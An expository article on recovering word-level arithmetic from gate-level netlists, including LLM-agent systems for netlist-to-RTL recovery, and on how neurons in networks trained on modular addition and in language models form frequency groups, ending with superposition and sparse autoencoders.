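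In Maggie, the researchers assigned an order to 605 of 843 pin groups. They couldn't compare these orders with the source code, so they checked them against the chip's behavior. They put a custom circuit board between the chip and the phone, recorded the chip's inputs and outputs, and used the recordings to simulate the netlist. With the words in order, they could read the numbers that moved through the chip and write out the computation as a Python program. The program's outputs matched the recordings. A wrong order in a word that the computation uses would probably have produced wrong numbers, so the match is good evidence for the order of those words, but not of the others. The computation controls the motor that makes the phone vibrate, for instance to imitate the click of a home button. The project took months.

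Klix and colleagues also tested the method on six open-source designs, each synthesized for two families of FPGAs. On average, it ordered 86% of the pin groups, and 97% of the orders they could check were correct. They took the registers from the source code for this test, so an analyst who starts from imperfect groups should expect more errors. The share of ordered groups rose from 46% to 100% on one signal-processing design, but only from 31% to 62% on one small processor. Processors use different bits of the same register for many operations, so the same flip-flop may be bit 12 of an instruction and bit 0 of a field within it.

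### The half adder

Once the bits are in order, an analyst can ask what arithmetic the gates perform. One approach is to treat each bit as the integer 0 or 1 and write the gates as polynomials:

```
NOT a    = 1 − a
a AND b  = ab
a OR b   = a + b − ab
a XOR b  = a + b − 2ab
```

The formula for XOR gives 0 if both bits are 0, 1 if only one is 1, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 if both are 1. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, any square x² can be replaced with x.

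A half adder adds two bits a and b. It has a sum bit s = a XOR b and a carry bit c = a AND b. The carry has place value 2, so the value of the output is

2c + s = 2ab + (a + b − 2ab) = a + b.

The product terms cancel. What remains is the addition, with no trace of the XOR and the AND that perform it.

A full adder also takes a carry from the column to its right. In column i, its outputs satisfy

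2c_{i+1} + s_i = a_i + b_i + c_i.

If we multiply this equation by 2^i and add up all n columns, every carry between two columns appears once on each side and cancels. With no carry into the lowest bit, this leaves

S + 2^n c_n = A + B,

where A, B and S are the values of the words. The adder can have any width.

Engineers developed this technique, called algebraic rewriting, mainly to check circuits whose purpose they already knew. A program starts with the value of the output word and works backwards, replacing each gate's output with a polynomial in that gate's inputs, until only the circuit's inputs are left. The final polynomial depends on the circuit's function but not on its choice of gates, so it can also reveal an unknown function. *Formal Verification of Arithmetic Circuits by Function Extraction* reports results for circuits with operands of up to 512 bits.

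The selector from the beginning works in the same way. A NAND gate is 1 − xy, so each bit of w is

w_i = 1 − (1 − c·v_i)(1 − (1 − c)·u_i) = c·v_i + (1 − c)·u_i − c(1 − c)·u_i·v_i.

The last term is always 0 because c is either 0 or 1. Multiplying each bit by its place value and adding the results gives W = cV + (1 − c)U, which is the original line of RTL in algebraic form.

The method also works on `s = a + 5`, where the bits of one word had so little in common that comparing their cones failed. Let t be the carry into the highest bit, t = a_2 OR (a_1 AND a_0). Then

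```
s_0 = 1 − a_0
s_1 = a_1 + a_0 − 2a_1a_0
s_2 = 1 − a_2 − a_1a_0 + 2a_2a_1a_0
s_3 = a_3 + t − 2a_3t,   where t = a_2 + a_1a_0 − a_2a_1a_0
```

In the sum s_0 + 2s_1 + 4s_2 + 8s_3, the coefficients of a_1a_0 are −4, −4 and 8, and those of a_2a_1a_0 are 8 and −8. Both cancel, and the result is

S = A + 5 − 16·a_3·t.

The last term is the carry out of the highest bit, which a 4-bit result cannot store. The word is therefore A + 5 modulo 16, a very short description of four bits that do not resemble each other.

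In *Automatic word-level abstraction of datapath*, Yu and Ciesielski (2016) used rewriting to recover whole datapaths. Their method moves backwards from the outputs, looks for words inside the circuit, and matches the logic between those words to adders or multipliers. It depends on these intermediate words still existing, but heavy optimization often destroys them.

### When the order is wrong

Suppose an analyst exchanges the two outputs of the half adder. The value is now

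2s + c = 2(a + b − 2ab) + ab = 2a + 2b − 3ab.

When the bits are in the wrong order, the product terms no longer cancel. For a 2-bit adder, the correct order gives 2a_1 + a_0 + 2b_1 + b_0, which has four terms. Exchanging the two lowest sum bits gives nine terms, one of which contains all four input bits. Leftover products like these suggest that the order or the group is wrong, but they don't prove it, because the circuit may compute something complicated.

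The analyst can read the order of the inputs from the final polynomial. If it is x + 2y + 4z, then x is the lowest bit and z the highest. But rewriting has to start from an output word whose bit order is already known. *Verification of Gate-level Arithmetic Circuits by Function Extraction*, by Ciesielski, Yu and colleagues, lists this among the method's limitations.

For multiplication, the polynomial also shows which bits belong to which operand. The product (a_0 + 2a_1)(b_0 + 2b_1) expands to

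a_0b_0 + 2a_0b_1 + 2a_1b_0 + 4a_1b_1.

No term contains both a_0 and a_1, so they must belong to the same operand. The analyst has to look at the variables as well as the coefficients. In *Spectral Approach to Verifying Non-linear Arithmetic Circuits*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2019) identify operations partly by counting how many terms have each coefficient. Here, one term has coefficient 1, two have coefficient 2 and one has coefficient 4. But they point out that exchanging a_0 and a_1 gives a different function with the same counts.

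### Why the polynomials grow

The final polynomial of an adder is short, but the ones along the way can be enormous. The carry out of a single column is ab, which has one term. Each further column turns a carry with T terms into one with 3T + 1, because

c_{i+1} = a_i b_i + (a_i + b_i − 2a_i b_i) c_i.

After n columns the carry has (3^n − 1)/2 terms, which is 3,280 for 8 bits and more than 900 trillion for 32. In a correct adder these terms all cancel against terms from the sum bits, but a program that expands the carries separately has to store them until they cancel.

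If the circuit discards the final carry, as most adders in processors do, the extra terms never cancel. *WolFEx* (Ho, Chung and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a 2-bit sum without its carry, which has eight terms instead of four. The extra coefficients are −4, −4, −4 and 8. All are multiples of 4, so they disappear if the program calculates coefficients modulo 4. For an n-bit word, it can use modulo 2^n.

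A wrong bit order can cause the same growth, because the large polynomials of the misplaced bits do not cancel. For a wide adder, the program may run out of memory before it produces any result for an analyst to inspect. Yu, Yasin and colleagues (2018), in *Rewriting Environment for Arithmetic Circuit Verification*, report this effect for circuits with design errors and suggest treating it as a sign of an error. It is a weak sign, since the program can also run out of memory on correct circuits.

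Other terms are always 0, but a program may not notice this until late. In a half adder, the carry and the sum bit are never both 1, so their product is

ab(a + b − 2ab) = ab + ab − 2ab = 0.

If the program multiplies c by s before it expands them, it keeps this useless product, perhaps multiplied by many other terms. In *Formal Methods in Arithmetic Circuit Verification*, Ciesielski calls such terms vanishing monomials and describes strategies for removing them early. Before rewriting starts, *Arisca* (2026) marks parts of the circuit that are likely to produce them.

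The most effective remedy is to find the adders first. A program that recognizes a full adder can replace 2c_{i+1} + s_i with a_i + b_i + c_i without writing out the products. *Avoiding Big Integers* (2026) looks for such linear relations and expands individual gates only if it cannot find one. How well this works again depends on how much of the circuit's structure the synthesis tool has preserved. In the 2018 experiments by Yu and colleagues, the program took 0.1 seconds on a 64-bit multiplier built from simple gates. It took 35 seconds when the gates came from an industrial 14-nanometer library, and it exceeded its 100 GB memory limit with a 7-nanometer library, which had many gates with five or more inputs.

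### WolFEx

Ho and colleagues built WolFEx for a 2022 design contest, which asked participants to turn 30 heavily optimized netlists back into short word-level expressions. The contest supplied the input and output words with their bit orders. WolFEx does not need to find words inside the circuit. It rewrites an output word P as a polynomial and tries to factor out one input word X at a time, in the form

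P = Q·X + R.

For the selector, dividing by V gives Q = c and R = (1 − c)U. WolFEx then repeats the process on Q and R.

Some operations do not factor so easily. If X has two bits, X² is

(x_0 + 2x_1)² = x_0 + 4x_1 + 4x_0x_1,

because squares of bits reduce to the bits themselves. Dividing this by X leaves a remainder that no longer looks like an expression in words. WolFEx therefore also tests for powers directly. Comparisons such as "greater than" are worse, because their polynomials can grow exponentially with the width of the words.

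For these, WolFEx simulates the circuit on random inputs and searches for a short formula that fits the resulting examples. Suppose an output is 0 when a word is 4 or 6, and 1 when it is 8. The search might return "greater than 6". An equivalence checker compares this formula with the circuit and finds that the output is still 0 when the word is 7. With this example added, the search finds the correct formula, "greater than 7".

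A third method fits the coefficients of simple formulas by solving linear equations. Together the three methods solved 26 of the 30 circuits.

Ho and colleagues also tried the harder problem in which the program does not know which pins form words. The program starts with the low output bits, since in most arithmetic circuits each of these depends on all the inputs of the bit below it and some more. Rewriting only these few bits avoids the largest polynomials, and the program can identify the low bits of the input words from the coefficients. If every term with x_1 has twice the coefficient of the corresponding term with x_0, then x_1 is the next bit after x_0.

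The program then assumes that the whole circuit computes the same formula on wider words and uses simulation to place the remaining bits. For an adder, it sets the lowest bit of both operands to 1 and all other input bits to 0. The sum is 2, so the only output that is 1 must be bit 1. This version recovered all the multi-bit outputs in 17 of the 26 circuits that had any. The assumption could be wrong, but an equivalence check can expose the error.

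### Equivalence is not enough

Two systems from November 2026 leave much of this work to language models and use formal tools to check the results. Tang and colleagues' RTLREX, which recovered all 30 contest circuits, gives the model tools to run simulations, fit formulas and prove equivalence. RTLREX has a stricter standard of proof than WolFEx, which accepts a formula if its checker finds no counterexample before time runs out. RTLREX reports such cases as unknown.

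Proving that a large circuit matches its recovered RTL takes some planning. One contest netlist has more than 90,000 gates and computes a sum of 13 products. RTLREX built an intermediate circuit that kept most of the original gates but replaced the final summation with an ordinary network of adders. The original and intermediate circuits were similar enough for a standard checker to prove that they match. Algebra like that used for the half adder then proved that the intermediate circuit matches the recovered RTL.

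However, a gate-by-gate copy of the netlist would also pass a proof of equivalence, so passing does not show that a method has recovered words. Tang and colleagues therefore measure separately how often the code is equivalent and how often it describes the function in terms of words or fields. On 100 truth tables from another contest, RTLREX produced equivalent code for all 100 and word-level code for 80. The other 20 results were correct formulas about single bits. The same language model without the specialized tools produced equivalent code for 81 tables and word-level code for 74.

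Tang and colleagues decided by inspection which code was word-level. They excluded three of the model's unaided solutions because each computed a general formula and then replaced its result for a few listed inputs. That seems right, since a formula with a list of exceptions is partly a copy of the table.

LOCA, the system presented in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, requires the recovered code to be proven equivalent to the netlist and to have more than 60% fewer Boolean operators, so it needs no judge. The half adder's netlist has two such operators, an XOR and an AND. Copying the gates keeps both, which is a 0% reduction, while the expression `a + b` has no Boolean operators, which is a 100% reduction.

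LOCA solved 17 of the 21 combinations of model and design at least once, compared with 6 for whole-netlist prompts. Counting individual attempts, LOCA succeeded in 88 of 119 runs and the simple prompt in 7 of 152. The researchers had used most of these designs while developing LOCA's prompts, so they also tested five new ones:

| Model | LOCA | Whole netlist in the prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 20 of 25 | 20 of 50 |
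| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 13 of 15 | 36 of 50 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 14 of 15 | 34 of 50 |

LOCA still did better with every model, but the stronger models needed it much less than the main result suggests.

Some successes could come from models recalling designs they saw in training, since several of the designs are public. The researchers changed the behavior of one public design in four places. Given the whole netlist, Sonnet had recovered the original design in four of five attempts, but for the modified version it only returned copies of the gates. With LOCA, the smaller Haiku model recovered the modified design in all three runs.

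Overlap between groups caused some of LOCA's failures. A gate that feeds several registers belongs to several cones, and each agent receives its own copy. Later steps are meant to merge the copies, but in some runs on two designs, enough duplicated logic remained to keep correct code below the 60% threshold.

### What compression measures

The 60% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but LOCA stays ahead at every threshold from 30% to 80%. More seriously, code can score well on this measure without being any clearer. A table that lists the half adder's four outputs contains no Boolean operators either, so it also scores 100%. The researchers did not tell the models about the measure, and found that tables and similar constructs accounted for at most 9% of the netlist's gates in the proven results.

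They also tested whether compression makes code easier to understand, by asking Haiku questions about 42 equivalent versions of one design. Haiku answered 44% of questions correctly for versions compressed by less than 20%, and between 82% and 87% for those compressed by at least 40%. It scored 79% on the designer's own RTL. These results are encouraging, but they come from one model and one small circuit.

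Even very compact code may describe the wrong circuit if the analyst has misread the gates. In another experiment, the researchers gave LOCA some netlists with mislabeled gate types, such as AND gates labeled as OR. They compared the results for the true interpretation with those for eight alternatives. The true interpretation gave the most compact code, but the margin was about as large as the variation between repeated runs, and Sonnet also found compact code for some false interpretations. Each result had a valid proof, because the proof shows only that the code matches the netlist as interpreted.

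If the netlist is correct, the two conditions together provide some evidence about words. An adder with its bits in the wrong order has no short formula, so a wrong order should compress poorly. But this works only for operations that depend on bit order. The code for the 4-bit selector is equally short in all 24 orders, and every version passes the proof.

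## Neuron groups in a network trained on modular addition

An n-bit adder that discards its last carry adds modulo 2^n, so a result that reaches 2^n wraps around to 0. Researchers have trained many small neural networks on almost the same task, adding two numbers modulo p, where p is usually a prime. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues analyzed one of these networks and found that most of its neurons fall into groups. Each group represents the sum as an angle and, like a word in a circuit, has members, an internal arrangement and a value.

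### Five frequencies

The network was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, but with only one layer. It received a and b and gave each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit. An attention layer combined information about the two inputs and passed it to 512 neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of all pairs. It soon memorized these, but solved the other pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

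The network first turns each input number a into a list of 128 values. Nanda and colleagues studied how these values change as a runs from 0 to 112 by using a Fourier transform, which rewrites a series of values as a sum of waves. Each wave has the form cos(wa + φ), with w = 2πk/p and p = 113. The frequency k is the number of cycles the wave completes over the p numbers, and the phase φ sets where in its cycle the wave starts. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong, and later parts of the network used five of those six: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

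At each of these frequencies, the network places the number a on a circle at the angle wa. Adding numbers modulo p then amounts to adding angles, because p steps lead back to the starting point. The network can add the angles by multiplying sines and cosines:

cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b)),

sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb) = sin(w(a + b)).

The output weights then compare the result with the angle of every candidate answer c:

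cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is 1 for the correct answer and less for all others, though sometimes only slightly. At frequency 14, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 steps are almost a full turn. Adding the scores from the other four frequencies widens the gap. If all five have equal weight, this candidate scores 1.4 in total and the correct answer scores 5.

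### Sorting the neurons

Nanda and colleagues then tried to describe each neuron's activation with the sines and cosines of a single frequency and products of any two of these. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. They grouped these neurons by frequency, with 44 in the group for frequency 14. Consistent with this grouping, the output weights from those 44 neurons to the 113 answers contained almost nothing but frequency 14.

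The remaining 79 neurons did not meet the 85% criterion, so the partition covers only part of the layer, like the partitions that Subramanyan and colleagues obtained for circuits.

To check the explanation, the researchers changed parts of the network and measured its loss, which is close to 0 when the network assigns almost all the probability to the correct answer. Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

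| Change | Loss |
|---|---:|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their single-frequency formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten sine and cosine directions for the five frequencies | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

The last two rows are the most convincing. The network works with only the ten directions, two for each frequency, and does worse than random guessing without them. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

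### Phases within a group

The attention layer makes it hard to see what a single neuron contributes. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a simpler network without attention, which had 512 neurons and added modulo 23. Each neuron has one input weight for every number. It adds its weights for a and b, replaces a negative result with 0, and passes the result on through one output weight for every answer. After training, the weights of each neuron followed a single wave. Apart from their scale, they were

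input weight for a: cos(wa + φ),

output weight for c: cos(wc + 2φ).

All 11 possible frequencies appeared, so a group had about 46 neurons on average. Within each group, the phases were spread almost evenly around the circle.

The algebra is simpler if the neuron squares its input instead of cutting off negative values. He and colleagues could make this change in the trained network without causing a single error. (With cubing, accuracy fell to 3.6%, about the level of chance.) The neuron then adds the following amount to the score of answer c:

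(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ))² · cos(wc + 2φ)

= cos²(w(a − b)/2) · [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

The first term in the brackets is the score from the angle formula, and it is the same for every neuron in the group. The other two terms are noise that depends on the neuron's phase, so they cancel if the phases are evenly spread. He et al. compare this to a majority vote. Three neurons with phases of 0°, 120° and 240° would be enough for the noise to cancel exactly.

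*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes the same pattern for a more general form of modular addition, where each input has its own phase and the output phase is their sum.

He et al. also explain why each neuron ends up with only one frequency. The neuron's random initial weights contain every frequency. During training, a frequency grows faster if it starts out strong and its output phase is already close to twice its input phase, and the fastest-growing one soon dominates. A neuron's group therefore depends on its random initial weights, so the network has no counterpart to the designer's list of registers.

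### Why similar weights do not reveal a group

Many hardware tools group wires whose fan-in cones look alike. The natural counterpart here would be to group neurons with similar input weights. Take a network that adds modulo 5, with w = 2π/5, and three of its neurons:

| Input weights | a = 0 | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 3 | a = 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neuron A, cos(wa) | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
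| Neuron B, sin(wa) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |
| Neuron C, cos(2wa) | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

A and B have the same frequency and belong together, while C belongs to another group. A standard measure of similarity is the inner product, which multiplies the weights for each number and adds up the results. For A and B this gives

0 + 0.29 − 0.48 + 0.48 − 0.29 = 0,

and for A and C it also gives 0. By this measure, A is as different from its partner as it is from a stranger. The same happens for any odd p and any nonzero frequency, because cos(wa)sin(wa) is half of sin(2wa), which adds up to 0 over all a.

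Two neurons with the same frequency and phases φ₁ and φ₂ have a similarity of cos(φ₁ − φ₂) when their weights have the same overall size, so their similarity can range from 1 to −1. With a threshold of 0.8, a neuron would match only those within 37° of its own phase, about a fifth of its group. A method like REWIND, which picks one wire and adds everything similar enough to it, would split each group into several pieces.

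A method that followed chains of similar neurons could do better. With 46 neurons, neighboring phases are usually close enough for a chain to run around the whole circle, and neurons with different frequencies have a similarity of 0. But a chain needs a large group with clean weights. The method would also only give the researcher a set of neurons, without describing what they have in common.

The Fourier transform solves both problems by separating frequency from phase. Neurons A and B have all their strength at frequency 1, and C has all its strength at frequency 2. A researcher can then group neurons by frequency and ignore phase, much as Subramanyan and colleagues' tool ignores the order of a function's inputs when it compares bitslices.

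### Knowing the right basis first

Nanda and colleagues knew that the network was adding modulo p, and waves that repeat after p numbers suit that task. A different task may need different waves, as research on modular multiplication shows. Earlier studies had reported that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime use all frequencies, instead of the few used for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) attributes this result to the choice of basis.

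Multiplication becomes addition if each number except 0 is written as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat. To multiply 2 = 3² by 4 = 3⁴, one adds the exponents to get 3⁶, which is 1. Nguyen trained a network to multiply the numbers from 1 to 112 modulo 113, put them in the order of their exponents, and only then applied the Fourier transform. The criterion was again that a neuron should have more than 85% of its strength at one frequency:

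| Order of the numbers | Neurons that meet the criterion |
|---|---:|
| 1, 2, 3, … | 0 of 512 |
| By exponent | 496 of 512 |

Both rows show the same network, but a researcher who tried only the ordinary order would have concluded that it had no frequency groups. Even for this task, Nguyen found the mechanism in only about 80% of training runs with different random starts.

No reordering can turn multiplication modulo 6 into addition, because multiplying by 2 loses information (2 × 1 and 2 × 4 both give 2). *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) notes that earlier work had concentrated on operations that don't lose information this way, and studies multiplication with composite moduli separately.

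Hardware tools also rely on prior knowledge, such as a library of adders and multiplexers. Designers use the same few operations in most chips, so one library is useful for many designs. But nobody has a comparable list of operations to guide the choice of basis for most of what a large network does.

### Clocks and pizzas

The formula for a single neuron contains a factor, cos²(w(a − b)/2), that does not appear in the angle formula. Because of this factor, a group's signal depends on how far apart the two inputs are. If they are almost half a turn apart, the group contributes hardly anything.

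Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that a similar factor distinguishes two algorithms. In the Clock algorithm, which is the one Nanda and colleagues described, the network adds the angles, and the score of c is cos(w(a + b − c)). In the Pizza algorithm, it takes the midpoint between the points for a and b. The midpoint lies on a line through the center of the circle, and the direction of this line depends only on a + b. The score is

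|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

On a clock face, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, and so do 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the center, although their sums are 8 and 10, so the midpoint on a single circle isn't enough to distinguish the sums.

Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59. In one of them, the attention layer combined the two inputs in the same way for every pair. When they reduced this network's inputs to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula 75%. The network's accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three, because inputs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A network with ordinary attention did not show the Pizza formula's dependence on a − b, and they concluded that it used the Clock algorithm.

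*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) questions whether these are really two algorithms and proposes one description for all such networks, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to this theorem, remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each frequency group in the network similarly narrows the answer down to numbers that lie close together on its circle, and only the correct answer fits all the groups well. The paper predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Experiments confirmed this for networks that learn their own representation of the inputs or have several layers of neurons.

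McCracken and colleagues also found exceptions to the one-frequency rule. In narrow networks, some neurons had a weaker second frequency, so putting each neuron in only one group would leave out part of what they do. In transformers with several layers, the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b* described the first layer well, but describing many neurons in later layers also required waves in *a* + *b*.

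In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to all the neurons of one frequency in one of Zhong and colleagues' Clock networks. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed the same flat disc as in the Pizza network. Across hundreds of trained networks, the phases in Clock and Pizza networks had almost the same distribution. The disc appears whenever each neuron has the same phase for a as for b. If the two phases are independent, as in networks that receive a and b through separate weights, the points form a torus, the surface of a ring, in four dimensions.

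This is strong evidence that the two types of network represent their inputs in the same way in the first layer, but their outputs can still differ. Zhong and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 that is low when the logits depend strongly on a − b, and their two main networks scored 0.17 and 0.85. Saying that both networks use the same algorithm therefore ignores some real differences.

All these researchers sort neurons by frequency, but finding the right groups did not settle how the network uses them. Similarly, finding the words in a circuit does not show which operation connects them.

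### Phases and bits

A bit's position determines how much it adds to the value of a word, and a neuron's phase φ has the same role in a frequency group. If the neurons square their inputs and the phases are evenly spread, two weighted sums over the group recover the angle w(a + b). The sum with weights cos(2φ) is proportional to cos(w(a + b)), and the sum with weights −sin(2φ) is proportional to sin(w(a + b)). These sums correspond to the ten directions in Nanda and colleagues' network. The expected sines and cosines explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the activations they measured along those directions.

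Unlike bit positions, however, phases vary continuously. In a group of 46 neurons with evenly spread phases, neighbors are about 8° apart. Swapping two neighbors hardly changes the result, but swapping two bits of a word can change its value a great deal.

Phases are also redundant. If one of the 46 neurons fails, the noise terms no longer cancel completely, but the leftover noise is at most 3/45, or about 7%, of the signal from the other 45. If a word is missing one bit, by contrast, it could have either of two values, and the other bits don't show which is correct.

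The frequencies also represent overlapping information. For a prime p, every frequency places the p possible sums at p different angles, so any one group could in principle identify the answer. The network uses several groups because neighboring angles are too close together to separate reliably. Each bit of a word, by contrast, carries information that the other bits lack.

This redundancy makes grouping mistakes harder to notice. A bit in the wrong word usually produces wrong numbers when someone simulates the circuit. But if a researcher assigned one neuron to the wrong frequency, replacing that neuron with the wrong formula might barely affect the loss. The experiments by Nanda and colleagues are therefore much better evidence for the groups as a whole than for the assignment of each neuron.

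### Numbers in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, along with everything else, so there is less reason to expect tidy groups. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number by its position along a line and on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a helix.

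Bits are also periodic. As a number counts up, its lowest bit repeats with period 2, the next with period 4, and the third with period 8. The periods in the language models fit decimal numbers instead. Period 2 separates even from odd numbers, and period 10 gives the last digit.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether a model uses the helix by giving it a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing its internal representation of that number with a helix fitted to the right one. At the most effective layer, this raised the logit of the correct answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the model's own representation of the right number and 3.1 for a fitted polynomial with as many terms as the helix. The helix thus captures most of what the model needs for addition. It worked less well on some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways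 too.

The individual neurons looked less tidy. In the model GPT-J, about 1% of the neurons were enough to solve 80% of the sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark described each neuron's input with a formula that combined all four periods for a, b and a + b. Using these formulas in place of the real values gave about 75% of the performance. They could not isolate how the model turns the helices for a and b into the one for a + b.

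Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a much cleaner grouping in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the same three models. They first located the part of the activation space that carries the sum by replacing the values along different directions and testing which replacements changed the answer. They then found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, whose output points mainly into this space. These neurons fell into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group responded to the sum with its own period and wrote its output to directions with the same period. The model used the same neurons for questions about hours, weekdays and months.

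When Feucht and colleagues switched off these 28 neurons, accuracy on addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they switched off all the other neurons in the layer instead, it fell only to 86%. Most of the new errors involved two large numbers, so they suspect that their cutoff excluded some neurons with long periods.

The group with period 2 has only two neurons, which respond to odd and even sums. Without them, the model gave more probability to neighboring numbers with the wrong parity. The two neurons function roughly as the lowest bit, with little redundancy between them.

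Periodic patterns alone would have been weak evidence for such groups. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number representations of every language model they examined. The same peaks appear in counts of how often each number occurs in text. They trained several types of network on the same data and tested whether a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from its representation. For a transformer, the classifier scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For an LSTM, an older type of network, it did no better than chance, although the LSTM's peak at period 10 was even stronger. The LSTM's representations of numbers with the same last digit varied so much in other ways that the classes overlapped. A Fourier transform can therefore suggest a group that the model has no simple way to use, and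 researchers need experiments like those on the 28 neurons to rule this out.

The 28 neurons show that frequency groups can also occur in a large model, at least in one layer and for one kind of task. Their labels describe what they do when the model adds. They may also respond to text unrelated to numbers, in which case grouping them by period would describe only part of their function.

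## Sparse autoencoders: features as overlapping directions

A language model has to represent names, topics and grammar as well as sums. It probably has to represent more properties than a layer has neurons. If it does this by superposition, using a direction for each feature and letting the directions be non-orthogonal, each neuron contributes to many features. In that case, grouping the neurons cannot separate the features, however good the measure of similarity.

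### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer has only two neurons but represents three features, using directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart:

```
d_1 = ( 1.0,  0.00)
d_2 = (-0.5,  0.87)
d_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)
```

(Here the neurons can be negative, because the nonlinearity comes only when the next layer reads them.) If the features have values x_1, x_2 and x_3, the activation is h = x_1d_1 + x_2d_2 + x_3d_3. To read a feature, the next layer can take the dot product of h with that feature's direction and replace negative results with 0, an operation called ReLU. This gives:

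| Active features | Activation h | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The readout is exactly right when one feature is active. When two are active, it identifies the right features but halves their values, because the directions interfere. When three are active, everything cancels. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

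No partition of the neurons can recover these three features, since two neurons form at most two groups. A cover cannot distinguish the second feature from the third, since both use the same two neurons, and a change of basis has only two directions. Recovering all three features requires a list of three directions in the space of the two neurons.

A neuron can respond to several features without superposition. In the earlier example with the features h_1 + h_2 and h_1 − h_2, both neurons contribute to both features, but the directions are orthogonal, so a 45-degree rotation separates them completely. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same rotation to explain why it defines superposition by the directions of features rather than the responses of neurons.

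Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce such arrangements. Their small models had to compress a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then restore it:

x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where the columns of W are the features' directions. One model had five features of different importance and two dimensions. When the features were always active, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was 0 in 80% of the examples, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. The same kind of model without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. Larger spaces have far more room, because the number of almost orthogonal directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But Elhage and colleagues chose the features and their sparsity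 themselves, and they considered it very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are sparse, a researcher can look for a dictionary of directions such that each activation is the sum of a few entries. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) popularized this approach. Early work on small language models found entries for features such as DNA sequences and legal terms, and researchers later trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

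For an activation h with n coordinates, an SAE with m latents computes

z = ReLU(Eh + b),

ĥ = Dz + c.

The first line is the encoder, which turns the activation into a list z of m latent activations. The second is the decoder, which computes an approximate reconstruction ĥ of the activation from z. Each column of D is the direction of one latent, and z_i is the amount of latent i's direction in ĥ. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) studied SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents, for a layer of GPT-2 with 768 coordinates.

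Training adjusts E, D, b and c over many millions of activations to minimize

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z_1 + z_2 + … + z_m).

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The columns of D must have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking z and enlarging D.

The penalty also makes latents too weak. If h = d_1 and only the first latent is active, the loss is (1 − z_1)² + λz_1, which is lowest at z_1 = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the latent is 0.9 instead of 1. A TopK SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest latents for each activation. Two other common types are BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch of activations, and JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent and sets anything below it to 0.

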